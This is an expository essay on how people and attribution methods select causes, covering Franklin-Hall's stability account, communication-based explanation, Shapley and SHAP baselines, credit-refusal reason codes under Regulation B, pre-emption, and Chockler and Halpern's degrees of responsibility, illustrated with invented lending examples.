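Franklin-Hall doubts that purposes or comparisons can explain selection. When a brick breaks a window, people name the brick and not the absence of a wall in front of the glass, although nobody has specified a comparison. A theorist could reply that the comparison was implicit, but they could say the same whichever cause people had named, so the theory would be almost impossible to refute. Woodward's appeal to purposes is open to a similar objection unless we can identify someone's purpose without first seeing which cause they select.

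Her own standard, which favors explanations that make the outcome stable while excluding few possibilities, doesn't refer to the audience. To measure how much a factor contributes to stability, we imagine many small changes to the world before the outcome and count how often the outcome still happens. We then restore the factor wherever the changes removed it, and count again:

stability boost = stability with the factor restored − stability without restoring it.

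In a forest, small changes could easily prevent the lightning but would hardly ever remove the oxygen, so restoring the oxygen adds almost nothing. The factory normally removes oxygen, so restoring it there would make a large difference. Franklin-Hall also uses the account to explain why biologists say that temperature determines the sex of turtles, while chromosomes determine the sex of mammals. Sex depends on genes and environment in both, but a turtle egg could easily have been warmer or cooler, which would have changed its sex.

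The Venusians are therefore wrong if they name oxygen as the cause of the forest fire. The answer depends on how easily the forest could have lacked oxygen, which doesn't depend on how much oxygen there is on Venus. This is the clearest sense in which selection could be objective. However, the answer also depends on which small changes we consider, and Franklin-Hall takes no position on whether any set of changes is objectively correct.

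Franklin-Hall's standard also doesn't predict every choice people make. Suppose the lender that refuses people for either fault turns down someone with both. Restoring either fault guarantees a refusal, so both provide the same boost. The standard therefore gives no clear reason to choose the short history, though people probably would. She makes an exception for a car crash that needed an angry driver, high speed and a wet road. The full explanation includes all three, but a police officer may mention only the speed and a psychologist only the anger. She accepts that pragmatic factors determine which part each of them names.

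### What helps a listener act

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, treat such cases as typical. They assume an egalitarian notion of causation, so any factor that contributed is a true answer to "why?". The best answer is the one that most helps the listener:

goodness = listener's expected reward after the explanation − expected reward before it.

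In their main example, a thatched house burns down after a drought. Bob, who also has a thatched roof, asks why. He doesn't know whether the fire needed the thatch, the drought, both or either one, and considers all four equally likely. In fact it needed both. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are both true, and each rules out one of the four possibilities. But the thatch answer is more useful to Bob because he is deciding whether to replace his roof. In the model, his expected loss from keeping the roof is 1 point after hearing about the thatch, and only a third of a point after hearing about the drought. A perfectly rational Bob would replace it in either case. The thatch answer has an advantage because the model allows for listeners who sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when the stakes seem higher.

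Speakers often don't know what decision a listener faces. Harding and colleagues suggest that speakers then try to convey generally useful information, and model this with a game in which the listener picks one factor to change and scores if the change would reverse the outcome. At the both-faults lender, changing the payment record reverses the decision for the 60% of applicants with a short history, while changing history length does so for only 10%. At the either-fault lender, the figures are 40% and 90%. A helpful speaker would therefore name the missed payment at the first lender and the short history at the second, as people seem to do.

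Like the contrasts, the game can't explain why a cause's own frequency affects its rating. It also rewards the listener for reversing acceptances as well as refusals. If it counted only refusals that became acceptances, the two faults would tie at the lender that refuses only applicants with both faults, because removing either fault prevents every refusal there.

The account also explains how a true answer can mislead. In another example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he recently forgot, and asks Alice why Charlie is cross. She has time to mention only one thing, and says it is because Bob was late. Bob already knew this was one reason, but he can now infer that the birthday wasn't another, because Alice would have mentioned it to help him apologise. If Charlie was cross about both, Alice's answer is true, but Bob will make the wrong apology.

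### Ranking the reasons for a refusal

The same thing can happen when a lender leaves out a cause. If it refuses an applicant for both faults and mentions only the missed payment, its statement is true. But if the applicant assumes it has told her what she needs to know, she will conclude that her history was long enough. At the either-fault lender, she could then keep a clean record for years and not understand why a new application fails.

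Ranking causes adds the claim that one mattered more than another. Neither lender's rule supports this claim, because each treats the two faults alike. The either-fault lender's software may list "short history" first because short histories account for more refusals across all applicants. That correctly answers a question about the lender's customers, but an applicant who sees the list under the heading "most important factors in the model's decision" would reasonably think that the model had given her short history more weight. The lender could avoid this by stating the ranking's purpose, for instance to show which fault leads to the most refusals. The applicant could then check whether the ranking is correct, and object that she had asked a different question.

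## Attribution baselines as standards of normality

A lender has refused Iris a loan and wants to report how much each of two faults in her file, a missed payment and a short credit history, contributed. To calculate the missed payment's contribution, the lender has to compare her file with one that has something else in its place. It might use a clean record, the record of a randomly chosen applicant, or that of someone it accepted. The values it substitutes come from the baseline, the reference input or population for the comparison. People who imagine how an event could have gone differently also have to supply an alternative, and they tend to supply something normal. A baseline therefore acts as a standard of normality, whether or not the lender chose it for that purpose.

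### Dividing a refusal between two faults

Lloyd Shapley published his formula for dividing a joint payoff in 1953. Imagine that the players who earn the payoff join a team one at a time, and that each gets credit for the amount by which the payoff rises when they join. The credit depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

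Here φᵢ is player i's share, n is the number of players, and v(S) is the payoff the players in set S would earn. The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the players in S join before i.

To explain a model's output, we treat its features as the players and the output as the payoff. The value v(S) is then the output when only the features in S are known, but most models can't run with missing values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which averages the output over possible values of the missing features. It starts from the average output when no feature is known, called the base value, and measures how the average changes as each feature becomes known. Many versions draw the missing values from a set of other people's files.

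Suppose the lender refuses only applicants with both faults. We can count a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0, and use all applicants as the baseline. If both features are drawn at random, the average output is 0.06. It rises to 0.60 if we keep Iris's missed payment and draw her history at random, and to 0.10 if we keep only her short history. With both of her real values, it is 1. There are two possible orders, so each fault's share is the average of two steps:

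missed payment: ½ × (0.60 − 0.06) + ½ × (1 − 0.10) = 0.72

short history: ½ × (0.10 − 0.06) + ½ × (1 − 0.60) = 0.22.

The shares add up to 0.94, the difference between Iris's refusal and the average refusal rate.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. The numbers must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The proof takes the method of filling in missing features as given, so it can't be used to choose a baseline. Merrick and Taly (2019) point out in *The Explanation Game* that several methods are said to have this uniqueness but still give different numbers for the same decision, even when calculated exactly.

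### One refusal, five baselines

The table shows how Iris's scores at the same lender change with the baseline.

| Baseline | Missed payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Approved applicants | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| One applicant with neither fault | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One applicant with only a short history | 1 | 0 |
| One applicant with only a missed payment | 0 | 1 |

If we compare Iris with an applicant whose only fault is a short history, they share that fault, so it can't explain why the lender treated them differently. The formula therefore attributes her rejection entirely to her missed payment. If we compare her with an applicant whose only fault is a missed payment, the formula attributes the rejection entirely to her short history. The lender accepted both applicants, and its rule, Iris's file and the formula stay the same, so the choice of reference alone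 reverses which fault looks like the cause.

Merrick and Taly proved that the score against a population is the average of the scores against each of its members. Among all applicants, 54% have only a short history, 36% have neither fault, 4% have only a missed payment, and 6% have both, which leaves no difference to explain. The missed payment therefore gets 0.54 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.72. Most of this score comes from applicants who have a short history but no missed payment. The score describes how Iris differs from the lender's typical applicant, which may not be what she wanted to know.

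An average can also hide differences among the comparisons. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that people would rent 210 bikes in a certain hour. The time of day contributed only about 3 rentals on average, because it raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others. But it was the largest contributor in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Merrick and Taly suggest grouping references that produce similar attributions and reporting each group separately. Iris would then learn that the missed payment sets her apart from most applicants, while her short history sets her apart from a few.

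### The causal field

The philosopher J. L. Mackie used the term "causal field" for the circumstances that a causal question takes for granted, and argued that people look for a cause only among the differences within that field. His example was the question of what caused a man's skin cancer. If the question is why he developed it now and not earlier, the field is the man's own life, and exposure to radiation could be the answer. If the question is why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, the radiation is part of the field, and the cause has to be something else about him.

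A baseline makes the field explicit. If every reference applicant has a short history, replacing Iris's short history with one of theirs changes nothing, so her history scores exactly zero. In the same way, a factor that never varies within Cheng and Novick's focal set doesn't count as a cause. A baseline also allows for degrees. If 60% of the reference applicants have a short history, the lender takes a short history partly for granted, and its score shrinks accordingly.

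*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects Shapley values with Miller's finding that people ask questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?" Comparing Iris with someone the lender accepted fits this form well, because Q is then acceptance. Comparing her with all applicants fits it less well, because Q is then a base value of 0.06, which is not an outcome people ask about.

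Merrick and Taly therefore want the person asking for an explanation to choose the references. If grading software gives a student's work a B+, they suggest comparing it with work that received an A−, rather than with every submission. They tried a similar comparison on a model that used five features to predict whether a borrower would default, trained on data from the lending company Lending Club. The model gave a high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, too high for acceptance. Credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income all contributed 0.00 when they compared the application with all others, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 respectively when they compared it with accepted applications.

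Merrick and Taly say that without the second comparison, we would wrongly think these features were unimportant. The change is modest, however. The number of recently opened accounts came first in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11, and the second had a larger gap in risk score to explain, because accepted applications averaged 0.05 against 0.14 for all applications. A short list of reasons might have been much the same under either comparison.

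### Do attributions match human judgments?

For two factors, we can work out exactly when a population baseline agrees with people's choices. The following formulas are a derivation from the Shapley value and not a published result. Suppose two independent factors are both present in the case we want to explain, and that they occur in proportions p and q of the baseline population. If the outcome needed both, the first factor scores

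½ × (q − pq) + ½ × (1 − p) = (1 − p)(1 + q) ÷ 2.

Swapping p and q gives the second factor's score. The difference between the two is q − p, so the rarer factor scores higher, which matches human judgments. A factor's score also rises as the other factor becomes more common. This fits supersession, in which people gave Alex's coin more credit for his win when the dice roll was likely to succeed.

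If either factor was enough, each scores

(1 − p)(1 − q) ÷ 2.

At the lender that refuses people for a single fault, this gives 0.18 for Iris's missed payment and 0.18 for her short history. People would probably favor the short history, the more common of the two, but no choice of references can produce that preference. If a reference applicant has either fault, the lender refused that person too, so there is no difference in outcome to explain. If the reference applicant has neither, the two faults split the credit equally, so averaging over any set of references gives a tie.

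The formulas reproduce three of the four tendencies that Quillien and Lucas found in earlier ratings. The exception is for cases where either of two factors was enough to produce the outcome. In those cases, people rated a likely factor higher than an unlikely one, but a factor's Shapley value falls as it becomes more likely.

A tie does match people's choices in the version of the ball experiment where both blockers did their job. The same structure arises when the lender that refuses only people with both faults accepts an applicant with neither, and the applicant's two merits tie at 0.03 each.

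Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP with human judgments in two small studies. In one, 30 people explained a sickness score of 2 for a patient with a fever and a cough. The score would have been 5 with only one of these symptoms and 0 with neither. In the other, 52 people divided $5 among three men, who had jointly earned $1 for each question their best scorer answered correctly. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, so the second man gets some credit even though the others would have earned just as much without him. The most common human answers were much closer to SHAP's than to those of two rival methods, LIME and DeepLIFT.

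This is some evidence that people find Shapley's way of dividing credit natural. But the stories made the baseline obvious, because a missing symptom meant a healthy patient and a missing player meant no correct answers. The studies therefore didn't test whether people share SHAP's standard of normality. Participants also had to divide credit among all the inputs, which is a different task from naming a cause.

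### Is the preference for rare features a defect?

Merrick and Taly see the extra credit for rare features as a flaw. In their example, a moving company hires only men who are good lifters, and 90% of applicants are men and 50% are good lifters. If an attribution method draws each feature separately from these proportions, a hired man gets 0.075 for being male and 0.475 for lifting well, which matches the formula for two necessary factors. Merrick and Taly object that the model treats the two features identically, so the scores differ only because one value is more common.

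The objection is sound if the numbers are meant to describe the model. A score of 0.075 would mislead someone checking the company for discrimination, since no woman can get the job. But if a hired applicant asks why the company chose him over the other applicants, his lifting is a good answer, because nearly all of them were men too. Psychologists have found the same asymmetry in people and do not usually treat it as a mistake. The two uses need scores computed from different baselines.

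One way to remove the asymmetry is to draw every possible value equally often, which gives each of the mover's features 0.375. With numerical features, this can produce a strange standard of normality. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a well-educated person a low chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. With equally likely values, the explanation attributed nearly the whole difference, −0.79, to capital gains. The person had none, like over 90% of the people in the data. But a number drawn at random from a wide range is almost never exactly zero, so the method treated zero as unusual even though it was the most common value in the data.

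### High importance and abnormality

If attributions partly track normality, they might seem useful for finding abnormal causes. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2024), in *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG*, note that people select unusual causes, and write that in machine learning, abnormal events correspond to "deviant or higher feature importance values". They gave a language model a table of feature importance values and instructed it to explain an image classifier's decisions selectively, as people do.

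Their own example doesn't fit this claim well. The classifier labeled a street scene as a parking lot, with a probability of 52%. To measure importance, they removed one kind of object at a time and recorded how the probability changed. It fell to 17% without the cars and rose to 76% without the driveways, so the cars got the maximum importance of 10 and the driveways got 0. But cars are normal in a parking lot. Their method measures how much the label depended on each object in this image. It doesn't compare the image with others, so it can't show what is unusual.

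A population baseline does contain that information, but a high score still doesn't show that a feature is abnormal. At the lender that refuses people for one fault, a missed payment and a short history get the same score even though one is six times as common as the other. A feature that the lender ignores scores zero, however rare it is. If the lender refuses only people with both faults, the missed payment's score depends on how common each fault is. To find out whether a feature is abnormal, a lender would do better to look up its frequency.

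Tekkesinoglu and Kunze may have meant that a feature's importance value is deviant when it differs from the value the feature usually gets. That would be closer to abnormality, but it would require a record of the feature's importance values in other images.

### Two baselines in US credit regulation

US lenders that take their reasons for refusing credit from a credit score had to choose a baseline long before SHAP. The Federal Reserve Board's official commentary, in the eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, describes two acceptable methods for selecting these reasons. In both, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average, taken over either all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to either.

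For a score that adds up points, these methods are closely related to SHAP. Lundberg and Lee showed that if the features in such a model are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its contribution minus its average contribution. The lender that compares an applicant with all applicants is therefore calculating SHAP values, apart from the sign, with that population as the baseline. The other method changes only the baseline, to people who barely passed.

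The two methods can identify different main reasons for the same decision. Suppose a lender gives 10 points for a clean payment record and 20 for a long history, and requires 30 to pass, so it refuses anyone who lacks either one. Iris gets no points.

| | Payment record | Length of history |
|---|---|---|
| Iris's points | 0 | 0 |
| Average of applicants at the pass mark | 10 | 20 |
| Average of all applicants | 9 | 8 |

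Everyone who passes has exactly 30 points, so compared with them, Iris falls furthest short on length of history. Among all applicants, 90% earn the 10 points for payment record and 40% earn the 20 points for length of history, which gives averages of 9 and 8. Compared with those averages, she falls furthest short on payment record. The lender could therefore name either fault first and still be following a method that the commentary describes.

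The comparison with people at the pass mark seems more useful to Iris, since those people got the credit she wanted, whereas the average of all applicants includes the 64% whom this lender refuses. However, the first method also has a weakness, since its ranking depends on how the lender divides the points, even when the division makes no difference to anyone's application. If the lender gave 20 points for a clean record and 10 for a long history, it would still accept and refuse the same people, but the missed payment would come first.

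A lender could avoid this by explaining the decision rather than the score, but then the faults tie at 0.18. It is unclear whether a method that produces a tie counts as substantially similar to one that ranks one fault above the other. The commentary separately requires lenders to disclose the specific factor that led to an automatic denial, such as a bankruptcy at some lenders. That rule involves no average, so if regulators treated each of Iris's faults as a ground for automatic denial, the lender would not have to choose between the two baselines.

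Iris may never find out which comparison the lender made. According to the eCFR, a lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the period was too short. If her notice lists "payment record", the lender may have compared her with its successful applicants or with everyone who applied, and she cannot tell whether a different comparison would have put her short history first.

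### What usually happens and what ought to happen

A population baseline reflects only how often things happen, but people also judge normality by what is permitted. In the pen story, if professors and assistants took pens equally often, an attribution based on those frequencies would give the professor and the assistant equal scores.

The same thing could happen with credit. Suppose 10% of applicants have missed a payment, and another 10% have recently moved from abroad. If a lender refuses only people who have a short credit history and one of these features, the two features would get the same attribution score in otherwise identical cases. But only the missed payment breaks an obligation. If people judge these features as they judged the professor and the assistant, they should see the missed payment as more of a cause.

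Frequencies can also change while obligations stay the same. If a recession raised the share of applicants with a missed payment from 10% to 80%, the missed payment's score at the lender that requires both faults would fall from 0.72 to 0.16. The short history's score would rise from 0.22 to 0.36, making the short history the main reason. People might not switch reasons so readily, since they still tended to pick the professor in the version of the pen story where professors always took pens.

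A lender could build an obligation into the baseline by comparing Iris with an applicant whose credit history is equally short but who has paid every bill. This gives the missed payment a score of 1, but only because somebody decided which parts of her file ought to have been different. Someone who thinks the lender should not penalize short histories could just as reasonably compare her with an applicant who has the same missed payment and a long history, and the formula does not determine which comparison to use.

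Restricting the baseline to similar applicants can also hide a possible injustice, even though it sounds fair. If the lender compares Iris only with other 20-year-olds, nearly all of whom have short histories, her short history will score close to zero. The explanation would then omit the part of the rule that works against young people, because its effect is normal within that group.

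## Overdetermination, pre-emption and redundant features

At the lender that refuses people for either fault, Iris's missed payment and short history get equal scores whatever the baseline. Each fault was enough for a refusal, so the outcome was overdetermined, meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. Overdetermination is symmetric if all the causes take effect, as when two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment and either would have broken it. In pre-emption, one cause acts first and the other never takes effect.

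### Suzy and Billy

In the standard example of pre-emption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw is therefore not a but-for cause, yet people say that she broke the bottle and Billy did not.

Woodward argues that this judgment does not involve causal selection, because Billy's throw contributed nothing, so he expects normality to make no difference. Suzy broke the bottle whether she throws rocks every day or has never thrown one before, and whether or not she was allowed to. He cites a then-unpublished experiment on simulated collisions by Patricia Cheng and colleagues, in which the frequency of each cause had no effect on people's ratings. People rated the cause that acted first at the top of the scale and the other at zero.

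This result is unpublished, so it should be treated with some caution, but it fits how other researchers divide up the subject. Quillien and Lucas also think an event like Billy's throw is probably not a candidate for the ranking their model describes.

Henne and colleagues propose instead that people tend to favor earlier events. In a case Woodward describes, a bet pays out if either of two basketball players makes a three-point shot. One scores early in the game and the other late, and people say the early basket won the bet. Woodward replies that the late basket made no difference, because the early one had already won it. His reply works only if the first basket settles the bet. If the bookmaker checks the shots only after the game, neither basket pre-empts the other, and we would need a psychological explanation for any preference for the early one.

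### Holding the other rock still

Halpern and Pearl's definition, which applies the but-for test after changing other factors, can't separate Suzy from Billy if the model contains only the two throws and the bottle. The rule is then that the bottle shatters if either of them throws, which would describe two simultaneous hits equally well. The solution is to add variables for whether each rock hits the intact bottle:

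Suzy hits = 1 if Suzy throws

Billy hits = 1 if Billy throws and Suzy does not hit

bottle shatters = max(Suzy hits, Billy hits).

Halpern's stricter version lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle, so we can hold "Billy hits" at 0 and take away Suzy's throw. Then nothing hits the bottle and it survives, so her throw is a cause. The same argument doesn't work for Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock did hit and we can't hold "Suzy hits" at 0. As long as her rock hits, taking away his throw changes nothing.

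The test relies on a strange situation in which Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and still fails to hit it. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) admit that holding variables fixed can seem ad hoc, but defend it as a way to study what a cause does while certain features of the situation stay the same.

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, explains why anyone should want to ignore Billy's rock. He argues that statements about causes help people learn and communicate a causal model when they are unsure of some of its details. He counts a factor as a cause if the outcome depends on it in some simplified version of the model, made by removing certain links. Here he can remove the link between Billy's rock and the bottle. The bottle might then have survived without Suzy's throw, so she is a cause. Both definitions give the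 ordinary answer, but only because someone has put the order of the hits into the model.

### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions say whether a factor was a cause, not how much it mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. A factor that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes was decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each supporter scores 1/6.

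At the lender that refuses only applicants with both faults, Iris's missed payment and short history each score 1. At the lender that refuses applicants with either fault, the decision depends on one fault only after we remove the other, so each scores 1/2. The but-for test, which removes one feature at a time, would give each fault zero at this second lender, as if nothing in her file had led to the refusal.

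The degree of responsibility can also reveal a difference between the lenders when Shapley values don't. If each lender compares Iris with an applicant who has neither fault, each of her faults gets a Shapley value of 0.5 at both lenders. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that the degree of responsibility allows comparisons across models, while a value based on Shapley's formula compares the players within one model.

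It also describes a weakness of the degree of responsibility. Suppose players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. All three score 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. If no other pair is responsible, Shapley's formula gives player 3 two thirds and the others one sixth each.

The degree of responsibility also takes no account of frequency, so it can't predict which of Iris's faults people would name.

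Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0. If each thought all ten were equally likely to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

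For example, suppose someone with a short history misses a payment and thinks she is equally likely to apply later to either of our two lenders. Her degree of blame for the refusal is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. This figure is not a moral judgment, because the calculation ignores her intentions and whether she had any better option.

### Who lost the cooking contest?

In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado had people play a game in a team with three computer players and then assign credit or blame. The ratings correlated strongly with degrees of responsibility. But all the players had the same role, so people might simply have divided the blame among everyone who failed.

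*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) therefore gave the players different roles. In the first experiment, 83 students read about four chefs on a cooking show. Two make starters, one makes the main course and one makes dessert. The team wins if the main course, the dessert and at least one starter are good. A second experiment, with 61 students, used the same structure for a dot-clicking game. One of the two players in the starter role failed every time, and the table shows how much participants blamed that player.

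| Teammates who succeeded | k | Degree of responsibility | Blame, first experiment (7-point scale) | Blame, second experiment (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| The other starter | 3 | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| Main course | 1 | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| Main course and dessert | 0 | 1 | not tested | 6.95 |

When the other starter succeeded, participants put less blame on the player whose starter had failed, as the measure predicts. If they had divided the blame among the players who failed, that player's share would have increased, because fewer people would have shared it. Participants blamed that player most when both the main course and the dessert succeeded, so that the starter's failure decided the result. Success in the main course alone should also have increased the blame, but it made no significant difference in either experiment.

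The measure also gave a wrong answer when everybody failed. It assigns all four players 1/3, but participants blamed the main course and dessert more than the starters. Zultan and colleagues suggest that people consider how many ways there are to make a player decisive. A starter becomes decisive in only one way, if the main course and dessert both succeed. The dessert becomes decisive if the main course succeeds along with either starter, which gives two ways. Their revised measure combines the number of changes in each way, n₁, n₂ and so on, into a single number that replaces k:

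N = 1 ÷ (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …).

Each way of making the dessert decisive takes two changes, so N is 1 ÷ (½ + ½) = 1. The dessert's responsibility therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while the starters stay at 1/3.

Zultan and colleagues tested the revision on 40 people with a new game, in which the team wins if player D succeeds and either C succeeds or both A and B do. If all four fail, the original measure gives C and D 1/2 each, while the revised one gives D 0.6. Participants blamed D more than C in this case (19.25 versus 15.35 on a 21-point scale). But they blamed C less when B succeeded than when all four failed, which the revised measure did not predict.

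Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, says that the degree of responsibility captures how people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level". That seems fair for the effect of a successful backup, but it seems to overstate how well the measure fits judgments about players with different roles. Participants in the team experiments were also judging blame, and people might answer differently if asked what caused the loss.

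### One fact, two entries

Two features in a credit file may record the same fact. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a missed payment and accepts everyone else. A missed payment also automatically adds a warning flag to the applicant's file, but the lender's model never uses the flag. 10% of applicants have both entries and the rest have neither. How much did each entry contribute to the refusal of someone who has both?

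A feature attribution method has to estimate the model's output from the flag alone. One method draws the payment record from all applicants, which breaks its correlation with the flag and gives a 10% chance of refusal. Another keeps the correlation by drawing the record only from applicants with a flag, all of whom have missed a payment.

| What is known | Average refusal, correlation broken | Average refusal, correlation respected |
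|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Payment record | 1 | 1 |
| Flag | 0.10 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Shapley's formula gives the payment record 0.90 and the flag zero if the calculation breaks the correlation between them. If the calculation preserves the correlation, each gets 0.45, because whichever entry is added first provides all the information the other could.

Copies can also change the scores of other features. At the lender that refuses only people with both faults, Iris's missed payment scores 0.72 and her short history 0.22 when she is compared with all applicants. If we add one copy of the missed payment and account for the correlations, the missed payment and its copy score 0.33 each, and the short history rises to 0.28. With two copies, the three entries for the missed payment score 0.21 each and the short history 0.31. A lender that reports only the top reason would now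 name the short history instead of the missed payment, although its decisions and Iris's conduct haven't changed.

### Faithful to the model or to the data

Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi objected in 2020 that respecting correlations can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. Dominik Janzing and colleagues defended breaking correlations on causal grounds. In the real world, missing a payment raises the flag, but the model receives only the values in the file. If we change the flag's value and leave the payment record alone, the output stays the same. Breaking the correlation therefore correctly measures each input's effect on the output.

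The argument for respecting correlations is that breaking them tests the model on files that could not occur, such as one with a warning flag and a clean payment record. If the model was trained only on real files, its responses to these may be a poor guide to how it treats actual applicants. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues, whose 2020 paper connected Shapley values with Miller's work on explanation, saw problems with both approaches.

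One model refuses applicants with a missed payment, a second refuses those with a flag, and a third refuses those with either. All three make the same decision on every real file, because the two entries always match. If we preserve this correlation when we calculate the scores, each entry scores 0.45 in all three models. If we break it, we include impossible files in which the entries differ, and these let us tell the models apart. The payment record then gets all the credit in the first model, the flag gets all of it in the second, and they share it in the third.

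Such files can become possible. Suppose an applicant persuades the lender to delete her flag but not the missed payment. The lender will then accept her only if its model uses only the flag, so a score of 0.45 for the flag would mislead her if the model uses the payment record. Breaking the correlation gives the more useful answer to an applicant who wants to correct her file.

Someone checking for discrimination may want to know whether a model uses postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity. If the model reads postcodes but not ethnicity, a method that breaks the correlation between them gives ethnicity a score of zero. A method that respects the correlation may give ethnicity some credit, which could help a regulator notice the substitution. But any other unused feature that correlates with postcode could get credit too, so the score is a reason to investigate but isn't evidence of how the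 lender makes its decisions.

### Adding the causes between features

Two later proposals use knowledge of how the features affect each other. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed, keep only the orders in which causes come before their effects. A missed payment raises the flag, so the payment record always comes first and gets all the credit. Causal Shapley values, from Tom Heskes and colleagues, keep all the orders but use the effects of setting each feature by hand. Setting the payment record to "missed" raises the flag, but raising the flag by hand does not change the payment record.

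The table gives the scores for a refused applicant under each method, with the payment record first and the flag second.

| Method | Model reads payment record | Model reads flag |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation broken | 0.90 and 0 | 0 and 0.90 |
| Correlation respected | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.45 |
| Asymmetric | 0.90 and 0 | 0.90 and 0 |
| Causal | 0.90 and 0 | 0.45 and 0.45 |

The asymmetric method traces the refusal back to the missed payment, even if the model reads only the flag. This suits someone who wants to know what started the process, but it can't show which entry the model used. The causal method credits the flag only when the model reads it, and also credits the missed payment that raised it. Both methods require knowing the causal order. If two credit bureaus independently recorded the same missed payment, neither record would cause the other. The asymmetric method would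 credit both records equally, while the causal method would credit only the one the model reads.

The causal order may still not be enough, because people have to decide which of the routes in a causal model a lender may use. In a loan example from Halpern and Pass, gender affects the decision through salary and through how reliable the applicant seems. Someone might think it legitimate for a lender to consider salary but not a perception of reliability that depends on gender. To study the route through salary alone, Halpern and Pass hold perceived reliability at its actual value and change gender, just as we held Billy's rock at "does not hit".

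Halpern and Pass also want a definition of causation that allows backtracking, in which we imagine a different effect and infer that its causes must have been different too. Someone who imagines the flag missing might infer that the applicant had paid on time. Respecting correlations involves a similar inference from the flag to the payment, while breaking them does not. People do reason this way about causes, so splitting the credit isn't obviously a mistake, but it reflects what we can infer from the flag rather than the flag's effect.

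### Can one feature pre-empt another?

Suppose the either-fault lender uses a list of rules and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If the applicant has a missed payment, refuse.
2. If the applicant has a short history, refuse.
3. Otherwise, accept.

Iris has both a missed payment and a short history. The software refuses her under the first rule, for the missed payment, and never checks her history. The missed payment seems to pre-empt the short history, as Suzy's rock pre-empts Billy's. If a programmer swapped the first two rules, the short history would act first, but the lender would still accept and refuse exactly the same people. The order of the rules is therefore a property of the program and not of the function it computes, which maps each possible file to a decision.

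Halpern discusses a version of the forest fire with the same structure. Lightning and a match are each enough for a fire, and he adds a variable for "match but no lightning". The lightning is then a cause of the fire and the match is not. We can likewise add a variable to the list for whether the second rule applied. The rule did not apply, so we hold the variable at 0 and remove the missed payment. The lender then accepts Iris, so the missed payment is a cause. Removing her short history changes nothing, because the lender still refuses her under the first rule.

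Halpern also considers separate variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both". A lender's software might similarly look up an applicant's combination of faults and record a code specific to it. The table shows how Halpern's definition classifies Iris's faults in each case.

| How the software reaches the decision | Missed payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Checks payments first, then stops | cause | not a cause |
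| Checks history first, then stops | not a cause | cause |
| Looks up the combination of faults | cause | cause |
| Model leaves out how it decides | part of a cause | part of a cause |

An attribution based only on the final decisions can't reflect any of these differences. With all applicants as the comparison group, each fault scores 0.18 in every row.

The order of two lines of code can determine what caused Iris's refusal because it is part of what happened to her application. Someone could check it in a log, just as they could check on film whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern's view is that including a mechanism in the model suggests that we care about it, and the order matters if the lender takes the reason for the refusal from whichever rule refused her first. But that reason would be a poor guide to what she should change, since the second rule would still refuse her if she fixed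 only that.

The order in which the software checks the rules could also affect which cause people name. In earlier experiments, when either factor was enough, participants tended to choose the more common one, which here is the short history. If people think about a rule list the way they think about the two rocks, they should instead name the missed payment whenever the software checks it first, however rare missed payments are. An experiment could test this by showing people which rule the software stopped at and varying how common each fault is.

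## Minimal sufficient reasons

Iris's missed payment and her short history are each enough to guarantee a refusal, whichever rule the either-fault lender's software checks first. This suggests another way to explain a decision, which is to report a set of facts that guaranteed it and leave out any that weren't needed to guarantee it. Philosophers had this idea first, and computer scientists have developed it for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as "refuse" and "accept".

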